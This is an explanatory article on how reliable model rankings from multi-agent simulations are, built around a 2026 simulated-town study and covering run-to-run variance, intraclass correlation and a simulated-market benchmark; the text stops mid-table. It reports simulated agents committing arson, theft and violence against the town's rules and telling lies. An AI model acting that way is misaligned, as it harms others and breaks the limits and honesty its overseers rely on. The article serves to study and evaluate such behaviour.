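# How Stable Are Rankings of AI Models from Multi-Agent Simulations?

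## What lies behind a claim that one model was safest in a simulation?

A multi-agent simulation puts several AI agents into one artificial world and lets them interact. An agent is a program in which a large language model picks the next action (walk to the library, send a message, pay a neighbour) and a surrounding system carries it out. In 2023, researchers at Stanford put 25 such agents in a small digital town called Smallville, where they made friends and asked each other out on dates, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). Later projects put agents in Minecraft, markets and negotiation games.

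Experimenters can swap the language model in a multi-agent simulation, keep the rest of the world the same, and rank the models by the crimes, survivors or profits under each. The same model in the same world can do something quite different on a second run, in which case part of the ranking is luck. People still read the ranking as a statement about the models. A widely reported study from the spring of 2026 shows how a claim that one model was safest comes about.

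### Five copies of one town

The study comes from Emergence AI, a New York start-up that works on AI agents for businesses. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents. A full run lasts 15 days. Every copy has the same ten roles, including a scientist, an explorer, a conflict mediator and a resource strategist. The agents start with equal resources, empty memories and no opinions of one another. The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station, and its time and weather match New York City's. Agents can act only by calling tools, which are ready-made commands. There are more than 120 tools, including ones for keeping a diary, voting, hugging a neighbour and setting a building on fire.

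An agent's energy falls constantly. If it reaches zero, the agent dies and takes no further part in the run. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. An agent can also ask for a gift or steal, and one theft takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits. At the town hall, agents propose new laws, which pass with 70% of the votes, and can vote to remove an agent. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding resources.

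The five copies of the town differ only in which language models run the agents. Four have homogeneous populations, in which all ten agents run on the same model. These models are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with one town for each. The fifth town has a mixed population, with agents running on all four models.

Akkil and colleagues count a crime each time an agent punches another agent, steals credits or commits arson. They do not count failed attempts or threats. The table's crime totals and times of collapse come from Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World*, and its survivor counts come from the paper.

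| Town | Model behind the agents | Crimes | Alive at the end | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | within 7 days |
| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | after about 4 days |
| Mixed | all four | 352 | 3 of 10 | none, though seven agents died |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | none |

These differences are very large, but they are a little less exact than they look, because even a finished run with complete logs can yield more than one total. The blog post lists 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the agent-by-agent breakdown in the paper adds up to 237. Flora, an agent in that town, has 28 arsons in the breakdown and 56 in an appendix that retells its story. The team may have counted different things in each place, and the discrepancies don't change which towns come first and last.

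### How the result travelled

Angelo (2026) covered the study for Fortune on 28 May in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, under a headline that included "Claude was the safest". The article begins by comparing Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, which are brand names for families of models, and gives the exact versions further down. Angelo does not mention that the company ran each town more than once, or that the published figures came from a single run of each.

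Other outlets went further. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* concluded that if Musk's bot ruled the world, "total societal collapse would apparently follow". Newswav carried a report from The Independent with a headline in which Grok "destroyed the world". The Gizmodo article also notes that Grok's total covers four days and Gemini's fifteen, and that Emergence AI sells the sort of formally verified safeguard that the company recommends based on the experiment.

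The story was still circulating in late November, when Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, repeated the same figures and took them to suggest that commercially available models might ignore other limits too, such as a ban on handling pornographic material. A single 15-day run in one simulated town is weak evidence for that broader claim.

The study also appears in a public monitor of AI incidents kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. A language model writes the monitor's summaries from news articles. The entry of 14 May, OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), names Gemini and Grok as examples of models whose agents turned to arson, theft and violence. According to a second entry on 1 June, OECD's *Grok AI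 Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation*, Claude and Gemini "maintained order" while Grok caused the extinction of all agents.

The second entry is wrong about Gemini. The Gemini town had 683 crimes, the most of the five and more than three times Grok's total, and the number was still climbing when the run ended. The town also had ten survivors, which may be why the summary describes it as orderly. The monitor files the June event as an "AI Incident" with the harm type "Physical (death)", although nobody died outside the software. Both pages carry a notice that their content does not represent the OECD's official views. Still, a reader who looks up Gemini in this monitor will find it described as orderly in one entry and disorderly in the other, although both entries are based on the same study and, as far as anyone can tell, the same run.

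### What the authors claim

Akkil and colleagues are much more cautious than their readers. They write that the study "is not designed to rank models for production deployment". They report one representative run per town. They ran each configuration "several times" and found that specific numbers varied, but judged that each town's overall character stayed the same. They write, "We make no statistical claims about model rankings", and ask readers to treat the cross-town observations as illustrations of what the platform can show. The blog post has a similar disclaimer about causes.

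Where the paper defines the crime count, it says that a high count under identical rules points to a propensity "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". The paper warns against this inference in its limitations section, but a journalist who read only the definition could understandably draw it.

Neither the main text nor the appendices specify how many runs "several" means. Akkil and colleagues promise logs only for the representative runs, so readers can't use them to count the repeats. In June 2026, the readme of the project's code repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gave no count either and still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon". The paper also gives no rule for choosing the representative run. The published totals are probably near the middle of what the team saw if they picked a typical run, but may lie toward an extreme if they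 picked the run with the best stories.

The statement that each town kept its character deserves some weight, because only the authors have seen the other runs. It is hard to say how much, because they assigned the labels ("collapse", "stable deliberative governance" and so on) themselves, using a rubric they call intentionally coarse, and they haven't yet published a check of whether a second rater would agree. At least one label fits poorly. They gave the GPT-5-mini town, where everyone died, the label "dysfunction without governance", which their rubric reserves for a town whose population is intact.

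Coarse labels also leave much of the ranking undecided. The paper's summary rates violence as "none" in the Claude town, "low" in the GPT-5-mini town, "medium" in the mixed town and "extreme" in both the Grok and Gemini towns. Even if every repeat produced the same labels, they would support a broad contrast between the Claude and Gemini towns but wouldn't show how Grok and Gemini rank against each other. The Claude town had only two fewer crimes than the GPT-5-mini town. If one agent in another run of the Claude town had thrown three punches, and the GPT-5-mini town's count had stayed the same, the GPT-5-mini town would have ranked safest by crime count.

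The results describe only the model versions that were tested. Akkil and colleagues chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" variants to keep costs down across the five towns, which together logged 70,489 actions, and they warn that the vendors' flagship models might behave differently. The Grok version acted without a separate reasoning stage. By June the readme listed a second season with the newer Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. A claim about "Claude" or "Grok" in general assumes that a result for one version carries over to its successors, which the study doesn't test.

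### From one run to a tendency

We can confirm from the logs that no agent committed a crime in the Claude town. The claim that Claude is the safest model goes further, because it is about what the model tends to do, including on occasions that nobody has recorded.

A run is one complete execution of a simulation, and it gives one outcome for each thing measured. The Grok town's run was complete after four days because all its agents had died. A scenario is the world in which a run takes place, including its rules, prompts and roles. All five Emergence World towns share one scenario, except that the fifth mixes models. An outcome measure is the quantity used to compare the models, such as the number of crimes or the number of agents alive at the end.

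A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. With the same seed, a simulator produces the same chance events in the same order, such as the same weather or the same sequence of turns. The seed often does not control the language model, which chooses its words partly at random through a separate process, so two runs with the same seed can still differ. Akkil and colleagues' appendix of shared settings lists the starting credits and the vendors' default temperature (the setting for how random a model's choice of words is), but no seed.

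Suppose that someone runs a simulated town five times with the same model and counts 100, 150, 180, 220 and 350 crimes. The mean of these runs, 200, estimates the model's tendency in this scenario, which is the mean number of crimes it would produce over very many runs.

The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from the mean. For n runs with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, it is

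s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ].

In the example, the squared distances from 200 add up to 35,800. Dividing by 4 gives 8,950, which estimates the run-to-run variance, a measure of how much outcomes spread when the same model runs again in the same scenario. The square root is about 95 crimes. With a single run, n − 1 is zero, so the formula would require dividing by zero. One run therefore gives a poor estimate of the mean and no way to estimate how poor it is. Anyone who has only the published Emergence World totals cannot estimate the run-to-run variance for this reason.

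The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean rather than the spread of the runs:

SE = s / √n.

The standard error here is the standard deviation, 95, divided by the square root of the number of runs, 5, or about 42. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. More runs do not shrink the standard deviation, because the town is as unpredictable as before.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For a small number of runs, the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus t standard errors, where t comes from a standard table and depends on the number of runs. For five runs, t is 2.78 and the interval is about 83 to 317 crimes. The 95% means that if many researchers each made five new runs and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean. The method assumes that outcomes follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.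 Crime counts may not if one fight sets off the next, so with five runs the range is a rough guide.

Suppose a second model, again with invented numbers, has runs of 60, 130, 170, 240 and 300 crimes. Its mean is 180, slightly better than the first model's 200. If someone ran each model once, getting one outcome from each list, the second model would look safer in 14 of the 25 possible pairings and the first in the other 11. A reporter could confidently name a safer model from any of these pairings.

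For comparing models, the right unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one independent observation, is normally the run. By that standard, the published comparison has one observation per town. The caption to the paper's diagram of the platform instead gives the agent as "the unit of analysis". Ten agents lived in each town, but they were not independent, because they affected each other's behavior. Akkil told Shaastra that an agent who gets a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime "cascades as well". In the Grok town, one punch brought a punch in return within the same minute, and a theft and threats followed about an hour later. The 15 days of a run are not independent either, since each day starts with the grudges and empty accounts of the day before.

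The unpublished repeats could change this picture considerably, so their number matters. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had exactly the same tendency toward crime, only chance would separate their towns. With two runs of each, both Claude runs would still show less crime than both Gemini runs one time in six. The chance of all the Claude runs coming out lower falls to one in 20 with three runs of each and one in 252 with five. (There are 252 ways to choose which five of ten runs are the lowest, and only one of them includes all the Claude runs.) So "several" repeats could be weak or strong evidence. The evidence is weaker if someone picks the pair with the widest gap after seeing the results.

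The contrast between the Claude town and the Gemini town is probably not pure luck, since they differed by 683 crimes and the company says the character of the towns held up. But nobody outside the company can say how often the full ranking of five models would come out the same.

### New runs, new scenarios, other measures

A ranking can fail to hold in three separate ways, and evidence against one of them is not evidence against the others.

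Whether the models would rank in the same order in new runs of the same town depends on how large the run-to-run variance is relative to the real differences between the models. Emergence AI could largely answer this question for its own scenario by publishing the totals from the runs it has already made and the number of runs.

Repeating a simulation doesn't help show whether its safest model would also be safest in new scenarios. A thousand more runs of the same town would measure each model's tendency there very precisely but leave its behaviour elsewhere as uncertain as before. In Emergence World, for example, every agent has a need called Influence. The prompt lists asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", such as punching, among the ways to restore it, then adds that violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's instructions recommend "physical confrontations", and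 the intelligence specialist's include the words "Take what you can". A crime count from this town therefore partly measures how a model handles the conflict between such encouragements and the law. A model that handles it badly might be harmless in a town whose prompts contain no such conflict. All five towns also had the same ten characters and the same 15-day limit, as Akkil and colleagues acknowledge.

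The order of the five towns depends on the measure. The GPT-5-mini town had the second-fewest crimes but tied with the Grok town for the fewest survivors. The Gemini town, which had the most crimes, tied with the Claude town for the most survivors. "Safest" could refer to either measure, or to honesty, on which the order changes again. When Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the town's records, they confirmed more lies in the Claude town than in any other.

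## Why does the same model produce different outcomes in repeated runs?

Akkil and colleagues got different numbers when they reran the same Emergence World town with the same model. Chance can enter a run at many points, from the choice of a word to the scoring of the finished logs. Most of the resulting differences start small, but agents read and remember each other's messages, so one changed sentence can alter what a whole group does next.

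### The choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

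*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next actions. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of passing the case to a human, a 14% chance of asking a question and a 2% chance of denying the request. Two runs from this point would choose different actions about 53% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of looking up the order rises to 87%, and two runs would differ about 24% of the time.

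The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a researcher who controls the model, the text, the software and the seed can repeat them exactly. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, because the software then always picks the highest-scoring token. Runs can still differ at this setting, although many people expect them to be identical.

Fixing the random seed usually doesn't make repeated runs identical, because computers round the results of arithmetic. As a result, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. A commercial server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. According to *CoRun* (2026), the same prompt with the same seed can therefore produce different text depending on which other requests share the server. The rounding error rarely matters, but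 if two tokens have almost the same score, it can reverse their order. The model may then choose a different token, which can change the rest of the text.

Caching can also make outputs differ, even without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined requests sent one at a time, so no request shared a batch with another. Servers often store their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. This changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic.

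Engineers can write routines that give the same result for any batch, but these are slower. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a single request for repeatable results forced the whole batch onto the slower routines, cutting the server's output by 56%. This is why repeatable serving is mostly limited to debugging. Some vendors let customers set a seed, but promise only a best effort at repeatable results.

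### Chance in the world and in the scoring

Repeated runs can also differ because the simulator itself makes random choices. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković et al., 2025) simulated 30 days on a technology forum modelled on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. On each agent's turn, the simulator offers it the option of doing nothing and two other actions drawn at random from posting, commenting, reading, searching and sharing a link. The simulator also randomly draws every newcomer's age, education, interests and level of activity.

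A random seed can make such events the same in two runs, but only while both runs draw random numbers in the same order. If an agent takes one extra turn in the second run, the number that would have set its neighbour's menu may be used for something else, and random events no longer match between the runs from then on.

Even the agents' names can change the outcome of a run. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) examined groups of models in which each run gave the agents new names and identifiers, which then appeared in their conversations. Even at temperature zero, the runs drifted apart in meaning. For two of the models, the temperature-zero runs differed more from each other than runs at some higher temperatures did.

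The software that turns an agent's text into an action can also make outcomes differ between runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated the same clinical cases with the same agents. In each of three groups of five runs, the agent placed a referral four times, but in the other run the software could not read its command and the retry repeated the malformed text. A log would show no referral for that patient, although nothing suggests that the agent had decided against one.

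Live data add variation that no seed controls. Emergence World can feed its agents real weather, news and web pages, though experimenters can switch these live signals off. Akkil and colleagues gave all five towns the same weather and news schedules, which makes the towns easier to compare. A repeat in another week would use different news unless the experimenters replayed the old feed. Ten runs in the same week would share the same headlines, so even if their outcomes agreed, runs in a different week might turn out differently.

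Finally, an AI judge may score the logs. Emergence World doesn't need one to count crimes, because every punch, theft and arson command is recorded, but it does need one to detect lies. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search all the logged actions for deception, then checked its findings against the town's records. Of 28 flags in the mixed town, they confirmed 12, rejected seven and could not check nine. The rejected flags included true reports of theft and arson that the judge had marked as fabricated.

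Errors like these are partly systematic, so averaging over more runs would not remove them. Other errors are more random. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a test of 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero, with an automatic judge marking the answers, and the scores spanned 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. The paper lists borderline decisions by the judge as one of several possible causes. Researchers can measure how much the judge's decisions vary by having it score the same log again, without rerunning the simulation.

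### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing software

The most thorough measurement of the combined effect of these sources comes from agents that work alone. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that let a model run commands and read files) and two temperature settings, one of them zero. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

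Evaluators usually run each task once and publish the percentage solved. Across the ten runs, the gap between the highest and lowest percentages ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral-2 at temperature zero had the widest gap, solving 60.6% of the tasks in its worst run and 66.6% in its best. Standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points. An improvement of two or three points reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

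Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread of scores in any combination, and in several the spread was larger. It also changed how many tasks the agents solved. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and only 20.4% at zero. Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to get steadier scores, because even if it worked, the scores might describe the model at a setting nobody uses in practice.

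Bjarnason and colleagues also identified the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, the median was the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through. At temperature zero, it was the 56th. In one pair of attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. The model then planned to "search for" a piece of code in one attempt and to "check" the source in the other. In the first attempt, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

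A single attempt at a task is less predictable than the range of a few points suggests, because each score averages 500 tasks and most of the random variation cancels out. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the average corresponds to about 34 points for a typical task, on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 100. With the study's second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. For more than a third of the tasks, five attempts would therefore include both successes and failures.

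A simulated town is more like a single task in a coding benchmark than the whole benchmark, because each run produces one outcome. We can't apply the benchmark's numbers directly to a town, because coding agents have no neighbours who can punch them or vote them out. Those interactions could make a town's outcomes more or less variable.

### From one changed message to a different town

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop in which the model writes text, the software turns the text into an action, the world responds, and the response becomes part of what the model reads next. With several agents, each one's output also becomes input to the others.

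For example, two runs under Emergence World's rules might be identical until one agent, low on energy, writes to a neighbour. In one run the message is "Could you lend me a credit?" and in the other it is "I need a credit by tonight". The town's software records the message in the neighbour's memory. When the neighbour retrieves it later, the model receives a different prompt in each run and computes different probabilities for what to do. Suppose the neighbour lends the credit in the first run, but refuses in the second and labels the sender a rival. The refused agent steals instead. The theft empties the victim's account, so the victim can't recharge either, and the town has two desperate agents instead of one.

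Some of the town's rules make such a difference hard to undo. Deaths are permanent, and a single vote can decide whether a law against theft passes, so two runs that differ by one vote can have different laws from then on.

Akkil and colleagues write that small differences on the first day grew into qualitatively different behaviour by the second week, and that the towns ended up in a few distinct states rather than along a continuum. This is consistent with the amplification of small chance differences, but one published run per town can't confirm it. The towns had different models, so their paths might have separated anyway. Testing the effect of chance requires comparing runs that start out the same or nearly the same.

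Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five agents that debated a policy question for 20 rounds and chose among three options. They ran a small open model on their own hardware and controlled every source of randomness, so that exact repeats gave identical results. They then tested 20 versions of each of 12 questions, changing only the wording or layout and keeping the same facts, numbers and options. The debates still diverged over the rounds, and the committee's final recommendation often changed. When the agents judged alone, their decisions usually depended less on the wording, which suggests that debate amplifies the effect of small changes in wording.

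Shimao and colleagues also repeated debates with identical settings, using commercial models at temperature zero, and measured how far apart the committees' average preferences were in each round. For one question, their fitted growth rates imply that the distance between runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when all five agents used the same model and had no special roles. It grew about 2.5-fold when those agents had roles, and fivefold when the committee mixed models without roles. But it grew only about 2.4-fold when the committee had both mixed models and roles, so more variety among agents doesn't always mean more instability.

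Memory contributed to this growth. Agents normally saw the last 15 arguments, and when the experimenters cut this to three, the growth rate fell for all four questions they tried. Simulated towns with diaries and permanent records of who did what to whom may be especially prone to the same growth, although nobody has run this test in such a town.

### When interaction dampens a change

Interaction can also shrink a difference. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) measured both effects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other player none.

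The researchers told each agent to play strategically for long-term gain, and wrote this instruction as prose, as a bullet list or as a small table. They compared how much the format changed the agent's cooperation rate in two settings. In one, the agent faced four opponents with fixed rules, such as copying the agent's last move. In the other, it faced another agent with the same model and instructions, so that each could react to the other. Each condition had 30 runs. The table gives the change in cooperation rate in percentage points, first against the fixed opponents and then against the matching agent.

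| Model | Prose versus bullet list | Prose versus table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 → 75.2 | 58.9 → 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 → 77.7 | 42.9 → 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 → 35.7 | 7.4 → 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 → 1.3 | 5.5 → 7.7 (no clear difference) |

Interaction amplified the effect of the bullet list for three models and dampened it for DeepSeek. But for two of those three, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it dampened the effect of the table. So we can't classify a model by whether interaction amplifies or dampens effects.

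The cooperation rates suggest that the effect of a small change fades if the agents return to the same pattern of behavior and grows if they settle into a different one. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in about 98% of rounds with the prose instructions and 97% with the table. Both pairs settled into steady cooperation, after which the choice between those two formats made little difference. With the bullet list, they cooperated in only 23% of rounds.

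Ye and colleagues changed the instructions on purpose and compared averages, so their figures don't measure how much results vary between ordinary repeated runs. They do show that interaction between agents can either amplify or dampen the same kind of disturbance. The software could also affect the results, because it recorded a defection if it could not read an agent's answer after one retry.

Their second experiment put 100 agents on a simulated social network for 15 rounds. The format of the agents' profiles often changed whom they replied to or reposted. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only 59% of matched decisions had the same target in both profile formats, although that figure counts decisions without any target as disagreements. The tendency of like-minded agents to interact with each other was almost unchanged with Claude Haiku 4.5, but clearly fell with GPT-5.2. Depending on the model,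 individual choices can therefore differ a great deal without changing the group's overall pattern.

Tomašević and colleagues simulated a forum in which local decisions could set off a chain of replies or stop one, so activity rose and fell from day to day. Total activity was still encouragingly stable across runs. Over 30 independent runs, the number of new threads averaged 593 (99% confidence interval 577 to 610), which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 33 threads, less than 6% of the mean. The number of comments was similarly steady.

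Several features of the forum probably kept its totals steady across runs. Its agents had no memory and saw at most three earlier items when they opened a thread. The simulator capped how much each agent could do and replaced most of the population over time. With about 600 users per run, no single quarrel could change the total very much. We have much less reason to expect such steady totals in a town of ten agents with long memories and permanent deaths.

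Stable results can still be wrong. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes for a small error: it can pass through in proportion to its size, grow, or vanish as all the agents contract toward the model's default behaviour. When agents contract this way, repeated runs agree because every agent has become the same polite character, whatever its assigned role. This makes a ranking more repeatable, but the results are a poor guide to how a more varied group would behave.

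### What counts as one observation

How much ten agents who share a town count for depends on how strongly their outcomes are correlated. Suppose each agent's number of crimes has variance σ² over many runs, and any two agents in the same run have correlation ρ. When we add up m agents, the variance of the total contains m individual variances and m(m − 1) shared terms of size ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

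(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds what it would be with m independent agents. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the ten agents provide as much information as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

Adding agents to the same town hardly helps. With 1,000 agents and the same correlation, the figure only rises to 2.0, whereas a second run with ten agents would bring it to 3.6. The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and the true value depends on the scenario. It may be high in a town where one fight starts another. It can be negative where agents compete for a fixed pot of money, since one agent's gain is another's loss. We can't estimate the correlation from a single run, because we need to compare how much agents resemble each other within a run and across runs.

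The same problem is worse with actions because there are so many of them. Take the invented model from earlier, whose five runs had 100, 150, 180, 220 and 350 crimes, and suppose each run contained 10,000 actions. A researcher who has only the first run might treat every action as an independent trial with a 1% chance of being a crime. The standard formula then gives a 95% interval of about 80 to 120 crimes. The other four runs all fall outside it, as does the mean of 200. The interval is far too narrow because it accounts for chance differences between actions but not for whatever made the whole run peaceful or violent.

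Pseudoreplication is the mistake of treating many measurements of one case as if they were many cases, and it is easy to make with simulation logs. In Emergence World's mixed town, the two agents that ran on Claude committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, a rate of 0.04%, while the all-Claude town had none. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that living with other models can make Claude agents behave slightly worse. The rate may be much less precise than the large number of actions suggests. If actions in the same run had a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect would be about 83, and the 8,168 actions would carry about as much information as 99 independent ones. All three crimes also come from one run, and a single quarrel could account for them.

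Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by making the run their unit of analysis. A run of their social network contains up to 1,500 decisions, but it counts as one observation when they compare group outcomes, and the sample size is 30. The detailed logs are still useful for finding out how a fight began or which agents took part.

Repeated runs count as separate observations only if chance can affect each one. When Shimao and colleagues removed all randomness, exact repeats produced the same debate every time, so twenty of them contain no more information about the model than one.

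## How often does run-to-run variation change the order of models?

In published experiments, the chance that a new run reverses the order of two models ranges from almost zero to nearly one half. It depends on how far apart the models' scores are relative to how much each model's score varies between runs. The most useful data come from a simulated marketplace whose designers ran every model ten times.

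### Ten runs each in a simulated market

In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models each run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. A model starts with $80,000 and trades for 30 simulated days, which stand for a year of festivals and seasons. Each day it can order stock, set prices, advertise, answer customers and apply for permits. When it ends the day, the software updates demand, costs and deliveries. Products and supplier offers come from real listings on Alibaba.com. The 60 other sellers competing for the same buyers all follow scripts. One type, for example, aims for 95% of its competitors' median price.

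The outcome measure is final net worth, which is cash plus the discounted value of unsold stock and unpaid bills, minus debts. Each model had ten separate runs, 150 in total, and 51% of the runs lost money. The table shows the results in thousands of dollars.

| Place | Model | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 188.5 | 66.6 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 168.9 | 47.2 |
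| 3 | Fable 5 | 164.2 | 34.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 126.0 | 28.3 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 117.5 | 18.8 |
| 6 | Kimi K3 | 112.3 | 42.6 |
| 7 | Opus 4.8 | 93.9 | 36.7 |
| 8 | Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 31.8 |
| 9 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 89.4 | 51.0 |
| 10 | GLM 5.2 | 55.7 | 30.9 |
| 11 | Kimi K2.6 | 52.5 | 27.6 |
| 12 | Qwen 3.7 Max | 48.0 | 31.1 |
| 13 | MiniMax M3 | 43.1 | 35.2 |
| 14 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8 | 46.1 |
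| 15 | MiniMax M2.5 | 20.9 | 27.9 |

The best model's mean final net worth was about nine times the worst model's, but results varied widely between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean but also the largest standard deviation, and it lost money in one of its ten runs, while the next four models never lost money. Pan and colleagues attribute the variation to early decisions, which affect the money, stock and opportunities a model has later.

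### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in single-run scores that is due to lasting differences between models. Pan and colleagues derive it from a one-way random-effects model, which splits the score of model m in run r into three parts:

s(m,r) = μ + α(m) + ε(m,r)

Here μ is the average over all models, α(m) is how far model m's tendency lies above or below that average, and ε(m,r) is the luck of the particular run. The α values have variance σ²_b (b for "between models") and the ε values have variance σ²_w (w for "within a model"). If the two are independent, a single score has variance σ²_b + σ²_w. Two runs of the same model share μ and α(m) but have separate luck, so their covariance is σ²_b. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between two runs of the same model:

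ICC = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w)

An ICC of 1 would mean that every run of a model gives the same score, while an ICC of 0 would mean that the models have the same tendency and their scores differ only by chance.

Averaging the 15 squared standard deviations in the table gives a run-to-run variance of about 1,506 (in squared thousands of dollars), or a typical standard deviation of about $38,800. The variance of the 15 means is about 2,676. This overstates the real differences between models, because run-to-run variation still adds 1,506 / 10, or about 151, to the variance of a ten-run mean. Subtracting it leaves 2,525 for σ²_b. The ICC is therefore 2,525 / (2,525 + 1,506), or 0.626, as Pan and colleagues report.

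They also report that model identity explains 64.8% of the variation in scores, and that the other 35.2% is variation between runs of the same model. The 64.8% is slightly higher than the ICC because it doesn't subtract the chance variation that remains in each model's average score.

Averaging k runs divides the luck part of the variance by k, so the reliability of a k-run average is:

ICC(k) = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w / k) = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

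For five runs, this is (5 × 0.626) / (1 + 4 × 0.626), or 0.893. For ten runs it is 0.944.

We can use these figures to estimate how often two models would change order. Suppose that two teams evaluate the same models separately, and that the models' tendencies and the random variation between runs both follow normal distributions. The chance that the teams put a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders is then arccos(ICC) / π, with the angle in radians. The teams would order about 28% of pairs differently with one run per model, about 15% with five, and about 11% with ten, even though the ICC with ten runs is 0.944.

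An ICC also depends on which models are compared. Adding a few very weak models raises σ²_b, and hence the ICC, without making the leaders easier to tell apart. For the top three models alone, the variance of the means is about 166, while luck alone would produce about 261, so the estimate of σ²_b is negative. Analysts normally treat a negative estimate as zero. The estimate is also negative for the models in places 7 to 9. Estimates from three models are rough, but they provide no evidence of lasting differences within either group.

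### Comparing one half of the runs with the other

Pan and colleagues also checked the ranking directly by splitting each model's ten runs at random into two sets of five and ranking the models separately on each set. They repeated this 50,000 times. The rank correlation between the two lists averaged 0.898, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Both lists had the same top three models in 98.7% of the splits, though not necessarily in the same order.

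They also recorded how often the two lists had the same leader, but their reliability analysis doesn't report the figure. The table allows a rough estimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest average over all ten runs, so no other model can lead in both halves. If the half-averages are normally distributed, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads in both a little under half the time, so the halves usually have different leaders even though they almost always agree on which three models are best.

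The gaps in the table explain this. Third place is $38,000 ahead of fourth, while first place is less than $20,000 ahead of second and the leader's results vary widely. For two models whose means differ by d and whose standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the chance that one run of each comes out in the reverse order is approximately:

Φ[ −d / √(s₁² + s₂²) ]

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. For averages of n runs, both squared standard deviations are divided by n. The next table applies the formula to five pairs, treating the published means as the true means.

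| Pair (places) | Gap in means | Reversed with one run each | Reversed with five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 (1 and 15) | $167,600 | 1% | under 0.1% |
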